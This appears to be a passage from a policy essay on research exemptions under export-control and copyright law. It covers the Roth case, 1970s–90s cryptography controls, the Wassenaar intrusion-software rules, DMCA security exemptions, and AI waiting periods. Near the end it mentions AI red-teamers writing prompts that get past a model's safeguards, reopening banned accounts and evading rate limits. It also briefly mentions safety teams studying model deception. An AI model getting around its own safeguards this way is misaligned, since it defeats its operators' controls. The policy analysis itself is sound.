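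The exclusion did not protect Roth because he had agreed to the kind of restrictions that void it. Mackie's *Export Control Laws, Technical Data and Academic Research Projects*, a presentation by one of the prosecutors, shows that Roth and a university official signed a subcontract in April 2005 with a clause headed "export controlled data restrictions". The contract and subcontract also barred foreign nationals from the project. Roth had published on plasma before, and general findings in that field were open to everyone, but the project's test data was not.

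In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and wire fraud. He received a four-year sentence. On appeal he argued that the data was not military because the plan was to test the devices on a commercial aircraft first. The court held that controls apply at every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. Roth did not rely on the exclusion in his appeal.

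Roth's other main argument was about wilfulness, which a criminal conviction requires. He said the government had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List, the official list of controlled arms and related data. Martin and the other judges disagreed, holding that a defendant only has to know that the conduct is unlawful. They contrasted arms exports with tax law, where the rules are so technical that an ordinary person may break them innocently. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2011, according to the National Law Review.

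The ruling does not make every misreading of the rules a crime. The trial judge had told the jury that negligence, a mistake or an honest belief that the conduct was lawful would not be enough to convict. Witherspoon's warnings made it hard to claim such a belief about the trip to China. A professor who had never asked the export office might have had a better defence, which could discourage researchers from asking even though the system depends on them to do so.

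### The satellite exemption of 2002

One American exemption did cover things that researchers needed. In 1999, satellites, including scientific ones, moved from the Commerce Department's rules to the stricter arms regulations. In a passage reprinted by the American Institute of Physics, a congressional committee complained that vital research had been delayed. Some universities had turned down contracts because of the possible penalties.

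In March 2002, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations; Exemptions for U.S. Institutions of Higher Learning* let accredited American universities export most satellites and satellite parts "fabricated only for fundamental research purposes" without a licence, permanently or temporarily, and import them temporarily. A university could then send a research instrument to a partner abroad, whereas the ordinary exclusion would have protected only the findings.

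The exemption required the foreign partner to be a university or government-backed research centre in an allied country or a member state of the European Union or the European Space Agency, and only nationals of those countries could take part. The researchers also had to be free to publish their results and everything about the article, including its design. A Chinese doctoral student's nationality would have disqualified a project, and a company's laboratory could not qualify. The State Department (2014) has since returned some spacecraft items to Commerce control, so fewer projects now need the exemption.

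### Access to a new AI model

A newly trained AI model is an input to research, like the fermenter. Suppose Congress barred all research with a new frontier model for 90 days and, to protect safety work, copied the fundamental research exclusion into the law. A safety team that wanted to study how the model deceives its users could publish its findings, but the ban would still prevent it from using the model to produce any.

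A ban on using the model would also go further than the deemed-export rule, which restricts knowledge about equipment. Under the 2006 reading of that rule, a foreign student can usually learn to operate a listed machine without a licence. A waiting period restricts use of the model itself, for citizens and foreigners alike.

The satellite exemption is a closer precedent because it covered equipment, but its central condition, that the equipment be built only for fundamental research, does not fit frontier models. A university can build an instrument for that purpose alone, and an inspector can see what it is for. A frontier model is a general tool, and the same copy used to look for deception can also be used to write faster training code. Exempting the model itself would also exempt capabilities research, so the exemption has to apply to particular uses.

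Anthropic's 14-day wait already works that way, since it restricts only capabilities research. This avoids the gap in the fundamental research exclusion, but it makes the meaning of "use" as important as it was for the fermenter. An engineer might ask the new model to check a training script that an older model wrote. A safety team might build a debugging tool with the new model on the first day, and the capabilities team might start using that tool on the second. BIS needed more than two years to settle whether "use" meant one or all of six physical tasks, even though those tasks were easy to tell apart.

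## What happened when cryptography was controlled?

In cryptography, the study of how to keep messages secret, a research result and a controlled item can be the same few pages of code, whereas a fermenter is easy to tell from a paper about the microbes in it. US export law classed encryption as a weapon, and between 1977 and 2000 officials tried to restrict papers, inventions, grants, software and websites. They eventually gave up most of these controls.

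### The letter of July 1977

In the mid-1970s most American expertise in codes was inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1976 Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The two people share a public base g and a large public prime p, and each picks a secret number, a or b. One sends the remainder of g^a after division by p, and the other sends the remainder of g^b. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of g^(ab), which they use as the key. An eavesdropper sees both messages, but nobody had published a quick way to work out the key from them.

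Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material. Even so, the NSA considered their technique classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

In July 1977 a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He said that articles on cryptography fell under the arms regulations (ITAR) and that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had written on his own initiative.

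The researchers could not easily tell how serious the threat was. The arms rules covered any unclassified information that someone could use to design, build or operate a listed weapon. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) quotes an appeals court's remark that this would include the basic principles of the diesel engine, because military trucks have diesel engines. A wilful violation could bring two years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Hellman had earlier tried to keep out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid.

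Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that Hellman could legally publish. Hellman recalled Schwartz adding that the university would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell that October. Schwartz advised them not to, because Stanford might struggle to justify paying legal bills for people it did not employ. Hellman gave the talks while the students stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

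At MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had invented RSA, another method that lets strangers communicate secretly. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests. MIT later routinely sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

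The government's own lawyers doubted that it could stop such work. In a May 1978 memo, the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint, and American courts are more hostile to it than to punishment after publication. The memo was not binding, and the rules stayed in force.

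### The government's case for secrecy

The NSA had good reasons to worry about published research. Codebreaking had helped the US Navy win at Midway in 1942, and during arms talks in 1972 the agency had read confidential Soviet negotiating positions. A paper that exposed a weakness in a common cipher could prompt a foreign government to replace it, and the NSA would lose a source even if no one had stolen a secret. American codes were at risk too, because some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War and the agency was designing others to last until 2030.

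A published method cannot be recalled, so prosecution after publication would not undo the damage, and a trial might reveal more than the paper had. These are better reasons for prior review than officials usually have.

Hellman accepted that secrecy had helped the Allies in the war, but he argued that circumstances had changed. Businesses were moving their records and payments onto computers and would need encryption that the government was not going to provide. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became NSA director on the day Meyer wrote his letter, visited researchers in California and found them working on a problem his agency had not yet noticed. Wallerstein also thought secrecy weakened security, because foreign agents might manipulate commercial data that businesses had no good way to protect.

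### Secrecy orders and grants

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid a patent applicant to disclose an invention. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through a foundation, to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its professors. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no reason or end date for the restriction, and did not say whether he could appeal.

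Carl Nicolai and two other engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. An NSA history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that two of the agency's directorates had opposed secrecy. One official pointed out that the device used well-known techniques and that it was too late to "close the door" because so many similar systems were public. A third directorate considered the device dangerous, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

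After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October, but it kept the power to issue more. According to a 1980 report to the U.S. Congress, 6,149 orders for inventions of all kinds were in effect at the end of 1958, and between 4,100 and 5,100 over the next two decades. At the end of fiscal year 2020 there were 5,915, according to a figure in the comments on Schneier's page.

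The NSA also tried to influence which research was funded. In 1975 it claimed to be the only agency allowed to fund cryptology, but lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF) found no basis for the claim. Two years later an NSF official agreed to send proposals to the NSA for comment, but reserved the right to ignore unexplained objections.

By then, the NSA had approved the most important proposal, for the NSF grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". If expert reviewers could overlook RSA, a regulator reading AI research plans could easily overlook a large capability gain in a proposal about something else.

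In 1980 the NSA objected to new research proposals from Rivest and Adleman and offered to discuss funding the work itself. Adleman refused because he feared his results would be classified. The NSF funded him on condition that he hold back any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest's grant, which the NSF awarded in September 1981.

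### Voluntary review before publication

Inman first wanted a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen working without government help. The NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". At his request, the American Council on Education then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Diffie and Landau (2002) write that the agency hoped the group would recommend legal restraints.

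The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. It would reply promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, explaining them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the outcome.

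Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that voluntary review might become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce still called the system a failure, quoting a 1982 book by the journalist James Bamford that described it as "all but officially ignored". That description is hard to believe, because about 46 papers is a large number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. But the count doesn't show how many authors sent nothing. One scientist also turned down an NSF grant because he feared NSA control of his research.

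The NSA was not fully satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through, and that journals were reviewing papers at the same time as its own staff. The system lasted about a decade, until, in Inman's words, it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

Wallerstein attributes much of the arrangement's success to conditions that other sciences lacked. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and few of their papers caused problems. The NSA also used cryptography itself and had the expertise to judge the papers. AI has far too many authors for an arrangement that relies on people knowing one another, although only a handful of companies train the frontier models. Pierce adds that voluntary wartime censorship in the United States worked fairly well when officials published a narrow list of what to withhold. Hellman had asked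 the NSA for such a list.

### The book and the diskette

In the 1990s the dispute moved from papers to software. In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier whose last part contains source code for several encryption methods. The department said the arms rules did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition.

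Karn argued that the code was in the public domain and therefore exempt. The U.S. Department of State (1994) rejected his appeal by letter, replying that the exemption applied only to technical data, which did not include cryptographic software. Publishing the code in a book therefore could not exempt it from the rules.

The distinction had a practical basis, because a foreign buyer could compile and use the code on the diskette at once, while someone with the book had to type or scan it first. Karn had also written that the diskette was for people who wanted to add encryption to their own programs. But copying the text takes hours and requires no expertise, so the rule delayed foreign users only slightly.

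In March 1996, Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. He called the dispute a political question for the president and Congress, and held that the arms-export statute barred courts from reviewing the State Department's classification. He did consider Karn's free-speech claim but rejected it, treating the control as a regulation that did not depend on the ideas the code expressed. An appeals court later sent the case back because the government had changed the rules.

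### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the arms rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that nobody should be able to reverse. He thought it would be easy to build encryption from a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to prove it. The source code was less than four printed pages long and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

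He asked the State Department whether he could publish. It told him he needed a licence for the program, for a paper explaining the method and for a set of instructions in English. He sued, and in 1995, three years after he had first asked, the department said that it had never restricted the paper.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to those of the Commerce Department. The move was less of a relaxation than it sounded, because the new regulations denied encryption software the exemptions Commerce gave to published software and fundamental research. They also dropped the exemption for software already available abroad, and counted posting an encryption program on the internet as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from getting it. Printed code remained exempt, although the government reserved the right to restrict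 pages that were easy to scan.

Commerce now also had to handle Karn's diskette. Lewis, the official who classified it, told Karn that the new rules fully satisfied the Constitution.

Bernstein won in the district court under both sets of rules, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld his victory by two votes to one. The majority opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) compares source code to a mathematician's equations, because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. The government had argued that it was controlling only what the software did. The majority replied that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could not remove constitutional protection.

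The judges based their decision on how the licensing system worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy, and had no more specific criteria to follow. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The judges emphasised that their holding was narrow and did not classify all software as speech.

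Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to discuss ideas, but wrote that most people want it to encrypt their messages. He considered exporting it closer to supplying a tool than to making a speech. Bernstein could still have argued that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but Nelson thought he could not have the whole system struck down.

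In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the majority opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The opinion remains a useful account of the arguments, but courts need not follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and law. The Commerce Department said four of his five programs were under export controls. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but might need a licence to export an electronic copy. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that he might not be allowed to accept foreign students into his class.

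A district judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that people usually export encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". The Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000. *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000) holds that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider the code's function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. National security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. The appeals judges did not decide whether the encryption rules passed this test. They sent the case back to the district court because the government had just rewritten the rules.

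The rules also affected people who won no court ruling. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, was criminally investigated after encryption software was published on the internet. Prosecutors never charged him, but other programmers could see the risk. The *Bernstein* majority mentions his case and Junger's as evidence of wider suppression. It also cites the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), in which software vendors said they had reason not to criticise the licensing process because they depended on the officials who ran it.

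### Export-grade encryption

Officials could also permit encryption but keep it weak. Each additional bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, and so the work of trying them all. When IBM was designing the Data Encryption Standard, which banks later used widely, the NSA tried to persuade it to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, which left about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 1/256 as many as 64 bits would have allowed.

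Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had tampered with the standard. He has since said the aim was encryption strong enough to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country making a dedicated effort to break it.

Limits on exports had a similar effect. Companies could sell products with short keys abroad more easily than products with long ones, so some made a strong version for American customers and a weaker "export-grade" version for everyone else. In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to stop controlling some of the weaker products. The United States then adopted thresholds of 56 bits for encryption generally, 64 bits for mass-market products and 512 bits for products that manage keys (USIA 2000). The last figure is larger because methods such as RSA, which have mathematical structure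 that an attacker can exploit, need longer keys for the same protection. Even these weaker products needed a one-time government review first, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2000).

The weak options outlasted the policy. Programmers had built them into the software that secures web connections, and many servers still accepted them in 2015, when researchers disclosed two attacks called FREAK and Logjam. A browser and a server begin a secure connection by agreeing on a method of encryption. An attacker between them could interfere with this step to make them use an export-grade key, and then break the key. FREAK exploited weak RSA keys, and Logjam exploited weak versions of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. The export limits applied only to foreign customers, but the attacks also put Americans at risk.

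### Why the controls gave way

In January 2000 the Commerce Department lifted most of the restrictions. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to any non-government customer, and retail encryption products to foreign governments too. Exports to countries on the US list of terrorism sponsors remained restricted. American companies could send encryption to their foreign subsidiaries without prior review, and foreign employees in the United States no longer needed a licence to work on it.

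The rule also made it much easier to publish source code, including on the internet. Code no longer needed a licence if it was open to everyone and its author did not charge licensing fees for products built with it, though the author still had to notify the government. Openness had not helped Karn in 1994, but it now determined whether most academic code needed a licence.

Some controls continued. In 2002, companies could for the first time export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations without a licence, but only after a 30-day review (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2002). The Bureau still required reporting for other encryption and notification for public source code.

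The courts probably contributed less to this change than the fame of the Bernstein case suggests. Karn lost, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favour, and the ruling for Junger came after the liberalisation. The Wassenaar countries had also agreed to lift controls on weaker encryption products five months before Bernstein won his appeal. Still, the government had lost to Bernstein twice in the district court, and rewriting the rules reduced the risk of a binding defeat.

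Commercial pressure was more persistent. In 1982, American banks were already moving about $400 billion a day by computer. By the time of Bernstein's appeal, manufacturers, software companies and privacy groups supported him in court. The 2000 rule suited business but kept some of what the NSA wanted, since non-retail sales to foreign governments could still require a licence.

Foreign suppliers made the controls harder to justify. A foreign company could build a product from published methods and sell it without the weaknesses that American exporters had to accept. Officials knew this, since their ordinary rules exempted software available from foreign sources, but they had chosen not to apply that exemption to encryption.

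Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the NSA at first lost less intelligence than he had feared, because foreigners adopted the new cryptography much more slowly than he had expected. Hellman added that people who use strong encryption often make mistakes that let an agency read their messages anyway. Inman has since come to agree with much of Hellman's view. He said that today he would be more interested in how quickly researchers could provide encryption to protect private as well as government information.

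Hellman regrets how he reasoned during the dispute. He recalled being carried away by the chance to have an impact. He said he would still have done most of the same things, but that the work could have been as harmful as inventing nuclear weapons.

### Publishing about a model and using one

The speech rulings would be most relevant to a law that restricted publication of AI research. If Congress required a licence to publish a more efficient training method, a researcher could make much the same argument as Bernstein. The government could reply that publication would cause immediate and irreparable harm, which it did not claim in his case. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the design of nuclear weapons, but the government dropped the case after the information appeared elsewhere. The government would find it much harder to show such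 harm from a training method, since the harm would depend on what others later built.

A waiting period restricts the use of a model rather than publication. Under Amodei's proposed law, an engineer could publish a training method on the first day after a new model was trained, but could not use that model to improve the method. Neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* established a right to run a program, and the Ninth Circuit panel expressly left open whether even publishing object code counts as protected speech. A model's weights resemble object code more than source code, because computers run them but people cannot read them as an explanation of an idea. Anthropic's own 14-day wait raises no First Amendment question, because the amendment limits governments, not companies.

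A company might still challenge a legal waiting period as a restraint on speech, because engineers use models by writing to them in ordinary language. The *Bernstein* majority foresaw computers that would obey spoken commands, and wrote that this should not give the government "unfettered power" to restrain speech in advance. A ban on asking a model about training code could look like a ban on discussing a subject. The government would answer that it was restricting the machine's work, and that the engineer could still discuss training code with other people. The government's argument seems stronger, but none of these cases settled the question.

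The *Bernstein* opinion also suggests that an exemption would be easier to defend if it included clear criteria for approving safety projects, a deadline for decisions and review by a court. Without these, an agency would have the kind of discretion that the majority condemned. Amodei's limit of 60 to 90 days is definite, but he would let an agency extend it substantially. The encryption rules also had a 90-day limit, but it stopped applying once an official referred an application to the president.

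## Has exempting research by its protective purpose worked?

Exemptions for protective research have sometimes worked, but usually only after years of argument. Security researchers, who look for flaws in software so that someone can fix them, won relief from export controls on hacking tools and from an American copyright law. Virologists who make viruses more dangerous to prepare for epidemics have had less success, because officials have decided project by project whether their work may continue.

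### The control on intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar countries, which coordinate their export controls, added hacking tools to their control list. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the idea to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western commercial products. Britain and France negotiated the new controls.

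The Wassenaar countries defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defences that also extracts data or makes a program follow instructions from outside. Most exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) fit that definition. The countries controlled the systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. They wanted to restrict companies such as Hacking Team, which sold complete surveillance kits to governments, without stopping researchers from exchanging exploits.

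The US draft, published in May 2015 as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence to send the listed items anywhere except Canada. It covered "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" and some products for penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own network to find weaknesses. Almost the only exception was for exports to or for the US government. BIS would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

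The draft had no exemption for defensive work. BIS admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses, and it asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research. Privacy International had pressed for controls on surveillance exports, yet its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) finds no strong and clear protection for research in the draft, though it reports an assurance that exploits were not the target. According to the digital rights group EFF (2015), Britain had implemented the same agreement without affecting the reporting of flaws.

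### Why the draft caught defenders

BIS tried to reassure researchers with an FAQ. It said they would not need a licence to send someone an exploit or to explain a flaw and its causes, but would need one to share the technical information required to develop an exploit that reliably defeated a computer's defences.

Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that this distinction did not match how researchers work. Researchers need to explain to one another why an exploit works so that they can defend against all attacks of the same kind, not only the one they found. When a flaw was previously unknown, explaining its cause also enables others to exploit it. Software companies give priority to flaws that attackers can exploit despite existing defences, so the draft would have controlled the findings most useful to those companies.

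Bratus also listed defensive tools that fit the description of the controlled items. Antivirus companies run captured malware in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment designed to communicate with intrusion software. Cisco had released a tool that worked much like an exploit to defeat a piece of ransomware and recover the victim's files. Teachers give students deliberately vulnerable programs to attack.

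The exemption for published research would not have solved the problem. Bratus's group had to sign a non-disclosure agreement with the manufacturer to study smart grid devices, so it could not freely publish everything it found. Many of the graduate students were foreign, so a private discussion in the laboratory could have counted as a deemed export.

Google objected mostly to the number of licences it would need. Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a member of the browser security team at the company, estimated that it would have to request thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers discuss flaws across many countries by email, in bug-tracking systems and in person. Martin and Willis asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to a manufacturer to get it fixed. The countries adopted a similar exception two years later.

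### The Tokyo hacking contest

Japan had already implemented the 2013 control. At Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest planned for Tokyo that November, researchers would break into phones in front of an audience. The sponsor, Hewlett-Packard's (HP) Zero Day Initiative, would buy each exploit and immediately pass the details to the phone's maker. The purpose was plainly defensive, but each transfer might cross a border within minutes.

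HP withdrew. Its manager for threat research, Jewel Timpe, told Threatpost that the company saw no easy way to get licences "in real time". Ruiu (2015), the organiser, called the withdrawal the first real research casualty of the new wording in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* and looked for other sponsors. He also said HP had spent about a million dollars on legal advice, but Timpe would not confirm the figure.

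It is hard to blame the Wassenaar text alone. Timpe and Ruiu both said Canada's version of the control was much clearer, and HP still planned to sponsor the next contest in Vancouver. The Zero Day Initiative's *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (2017) set a registration deadline of 30 October 2017, more than a month before the Wassenaar countries agreed on any exclusion. By then another company, Trend Micro, owned the programme and may have judged the legal risk differently.

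### Exclusions for reporting and repair

BIS received almost 300 comments on its draft. It withdrew the proposal, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar countries to change the control itself. They refused to narrow the text in December 2016 but agreed a year later. The control on technology no longer applied to two activities, which US rules define as follows:

- "Vulnerability disclosure" is identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.
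- "Cyber incident response" is exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

These definitions depend partly on purpose, but they also name an activity and a recipient, so a researcher who has emailed a phone maker's security team can point to the email as evidence. The countries also narrowed the controls on equipment and software to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, which excluded many products that merely communicate with it.

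The United States took almost four more years to write its own rule. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) adopted the two exclusions and added a licence exception for most other exports of the controlled tools. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original Wassenaar decision. The 2015 draft never became law, so American researchers did not need licences under it in the meantime, but researchers in Japan and the European Union were already subject to the controls.

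Exporters decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exclusions and don't have to apply, though BIS can ask for information to check. They cannot use the licence exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool to break into a system without its owner's permission.

A researcher in Boston who finds a flaw in a router made by a private company in China does not need a licence to send the company a working exploit and an unpublished explanation of how to develop it. She may need one to send the same explanation to a friend in Shanghai who studies exploits but has no part in repairing the router. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirms that the exclusions do not cover routine sharing for general research, although such work may qualify as fundamental research if she intends to publish.

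Several people told BIS that the exclusions were too narrow. One wanted them to cover information that helps prevent incidents, as well as information about a particular incident. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2022) that much of the information they were worried about, such as descriptions of attackers' techniques, already needed no licence. It promised more guidance instead of new wording.

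BIS also refused to drop the licence requirement for people acting on behalf of certain foreign governments, including China's. One company had warned that it would need to check whether an independent researcher had government ties before replying to a bug report. BIS agreed that some exporters would have to make such checks but considered them necessary for national security.

Even so, the 2021 rule drew only 12 comments, compared with almost 300 for the draft. Some of the earlier critics may have tired of the subject, and several of the 12 commenters found the rule complicated. But earlier commenters had feared, in BIS's summary, that the control on exploit technology "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research", and that fear had largely gone.

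### Breaking digital locks

Security researchers had already spent years trying to get a workable exemption from a copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 generally forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of films and music, but software is copyrighted too, so the ban also covers locks on the software in a car or a thermostat. The National Academies' *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) called circumvention, the legal term for breaking such locks, "a bread-and-butter work practice" in security research. Film and music companies relied on the same researchers to design better locks.

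Congress had written permanent exemptions into section 1201 of the act. One allows encryption research on four conditions listed by the U.S. Copyright Office. The researcher must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, must need to break the lock for the research, must have made a good-faith effort to get permission first, and must not infringe copyright or break another law. A court also considers the researcher's qualifications and how they shared the results.

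The exemption for security testing is stricter because the tester must obtain permission from the computer's owner or operator. Digital Law Online comments that testers should give their results to the operator, and that the exemption does not excuse publishing them. The exemption suits a bank that hires someone to test its network, but it is of little use to a researcher who thinks a company is hiding a flaw in its own system.

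### The threat against Edward Felten's team

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to break its new methods of protecting recordings. Four of the methods were watermarks, faint signals in the music that a player could detect. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues reported that they had defeated all four. They gave up the prize money because accepting it would have required them to keep secret how they had done it.

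They planned to present a paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. Earlier that month Matthew Oppenheim, an executive at the Recording Industry Association of America, wrote to Felten on behalf of the music initiative. He warned that publication could go beyond what the challenge permitted and expose the team to legal action under the DMCA. The researchers withdrew the paper on the day of the talk. The association then said it had never intended to sue.

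The exemption for encryption research gave the team little reassurance. A watermark does not scramble anything, so a court might not have counted it as encryption. The DMCA also restricts supplying tools for breaking digital locks, and the team worried that a judge might treat a detailed paper as such a tool.

In June the researchers asked a federal court in New Jersey to rule that they could publish. They presented the paper at another conference in August, about four months late, and were not sued. In November the judge dismissed their case because no real dispute remained. Because the industry could end a lawsuit by withdrawing its threat, the next team to receive such a letter would have no ruling to rely on.

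### An exemption that expires every three years

Congress had also created a way to add temporary exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, decides which uses of copyrighted works the ban on breaking digital locks is harming. Applicants must show that the ban will more likely than not cause such harm in the next three years. Each exemption expires unless someone asks to renew it. In 2024, an exemption that let disabled people play video games with alternative controllers lapsed because nobody had filed a petition, even though the Office had earlier urged Congress to make it permanent.

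Security researchers obtained narrow exemptions for music CDs in 2006 and video games in 2010. In 2015, the Librarian approved a broader one for "good-faith security research" after a campaign by researchers including Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University. The exemption covered consumer devices, cars, voting machines and some medical devices, though for most of these it took effect only a year later.

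The exemption came with many conditions. Felten and Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, asked the Copyright Office to remove several of them. Researchers could break the lock only if they did so "solely" for security research, on a device they had acquired lawfully, and without violating any other law. The word "solely" created a problem for professors who also wanted to teach with the results. Under the condition about other laws, breaking an unrelated rule could also turn otherwise permitted research into a copyright violation.

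The Librarian dropped the list of device types in 2018 and the condition about other laws in 2021. Researchers can still be prosecuted or sued under those laws, but they no longer lose the copyright exemption as a result. The 2021 change came 23 years after Congress passed its own exemptions. The broader exemption is now fairly secure, and its renewal in 2024 met no serious opposition.

### The refusal for generative AI

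In the same 2024 decision, the Librarian refused an exemption for research on generative AI. The petitioners wanted to study whether AI systems produced biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing material. They feared that bypassing a system's safeguards for this research might count as breaking a digital lock. The existing security exemption might not cover their work, because bias is not obviously a security flaw.

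In *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises the Copyright Office in these proceedings, sided with the petitioners and supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. The agency doubted that section 1201 applied to many of the methods the petitioners described, but it argued that the uncertainty itself burdened important research.

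The Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption because it thought an exemption would not solve the problem. Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) attributes the harm to companies' control over their own online platforms. A company can close the account of a researcher who tests its chatbot in ways it dislikes, and a copyright exemption would not restore the account. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the decision was not a judgement on it.

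Researchers still got some of what they wanted from the refusal. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office made clear that three common methods do not by themselves violate section 1201: writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and evading limits on how quickly someone can send requests. This list is clearer than a "good faith" exemption would have been, because researchers can check a planned experiment against it. It does not protect them from other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

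The process took almost 17 months, from the call for petitions in June 2023 to the rule in October 2024. AI models changed greatly in that time, and the petitioners would have to wait three years for the next decision. The Library of Congress itself called section 1201 "ill-suited" to fundamental policy questions about new technology.

### The pause on gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

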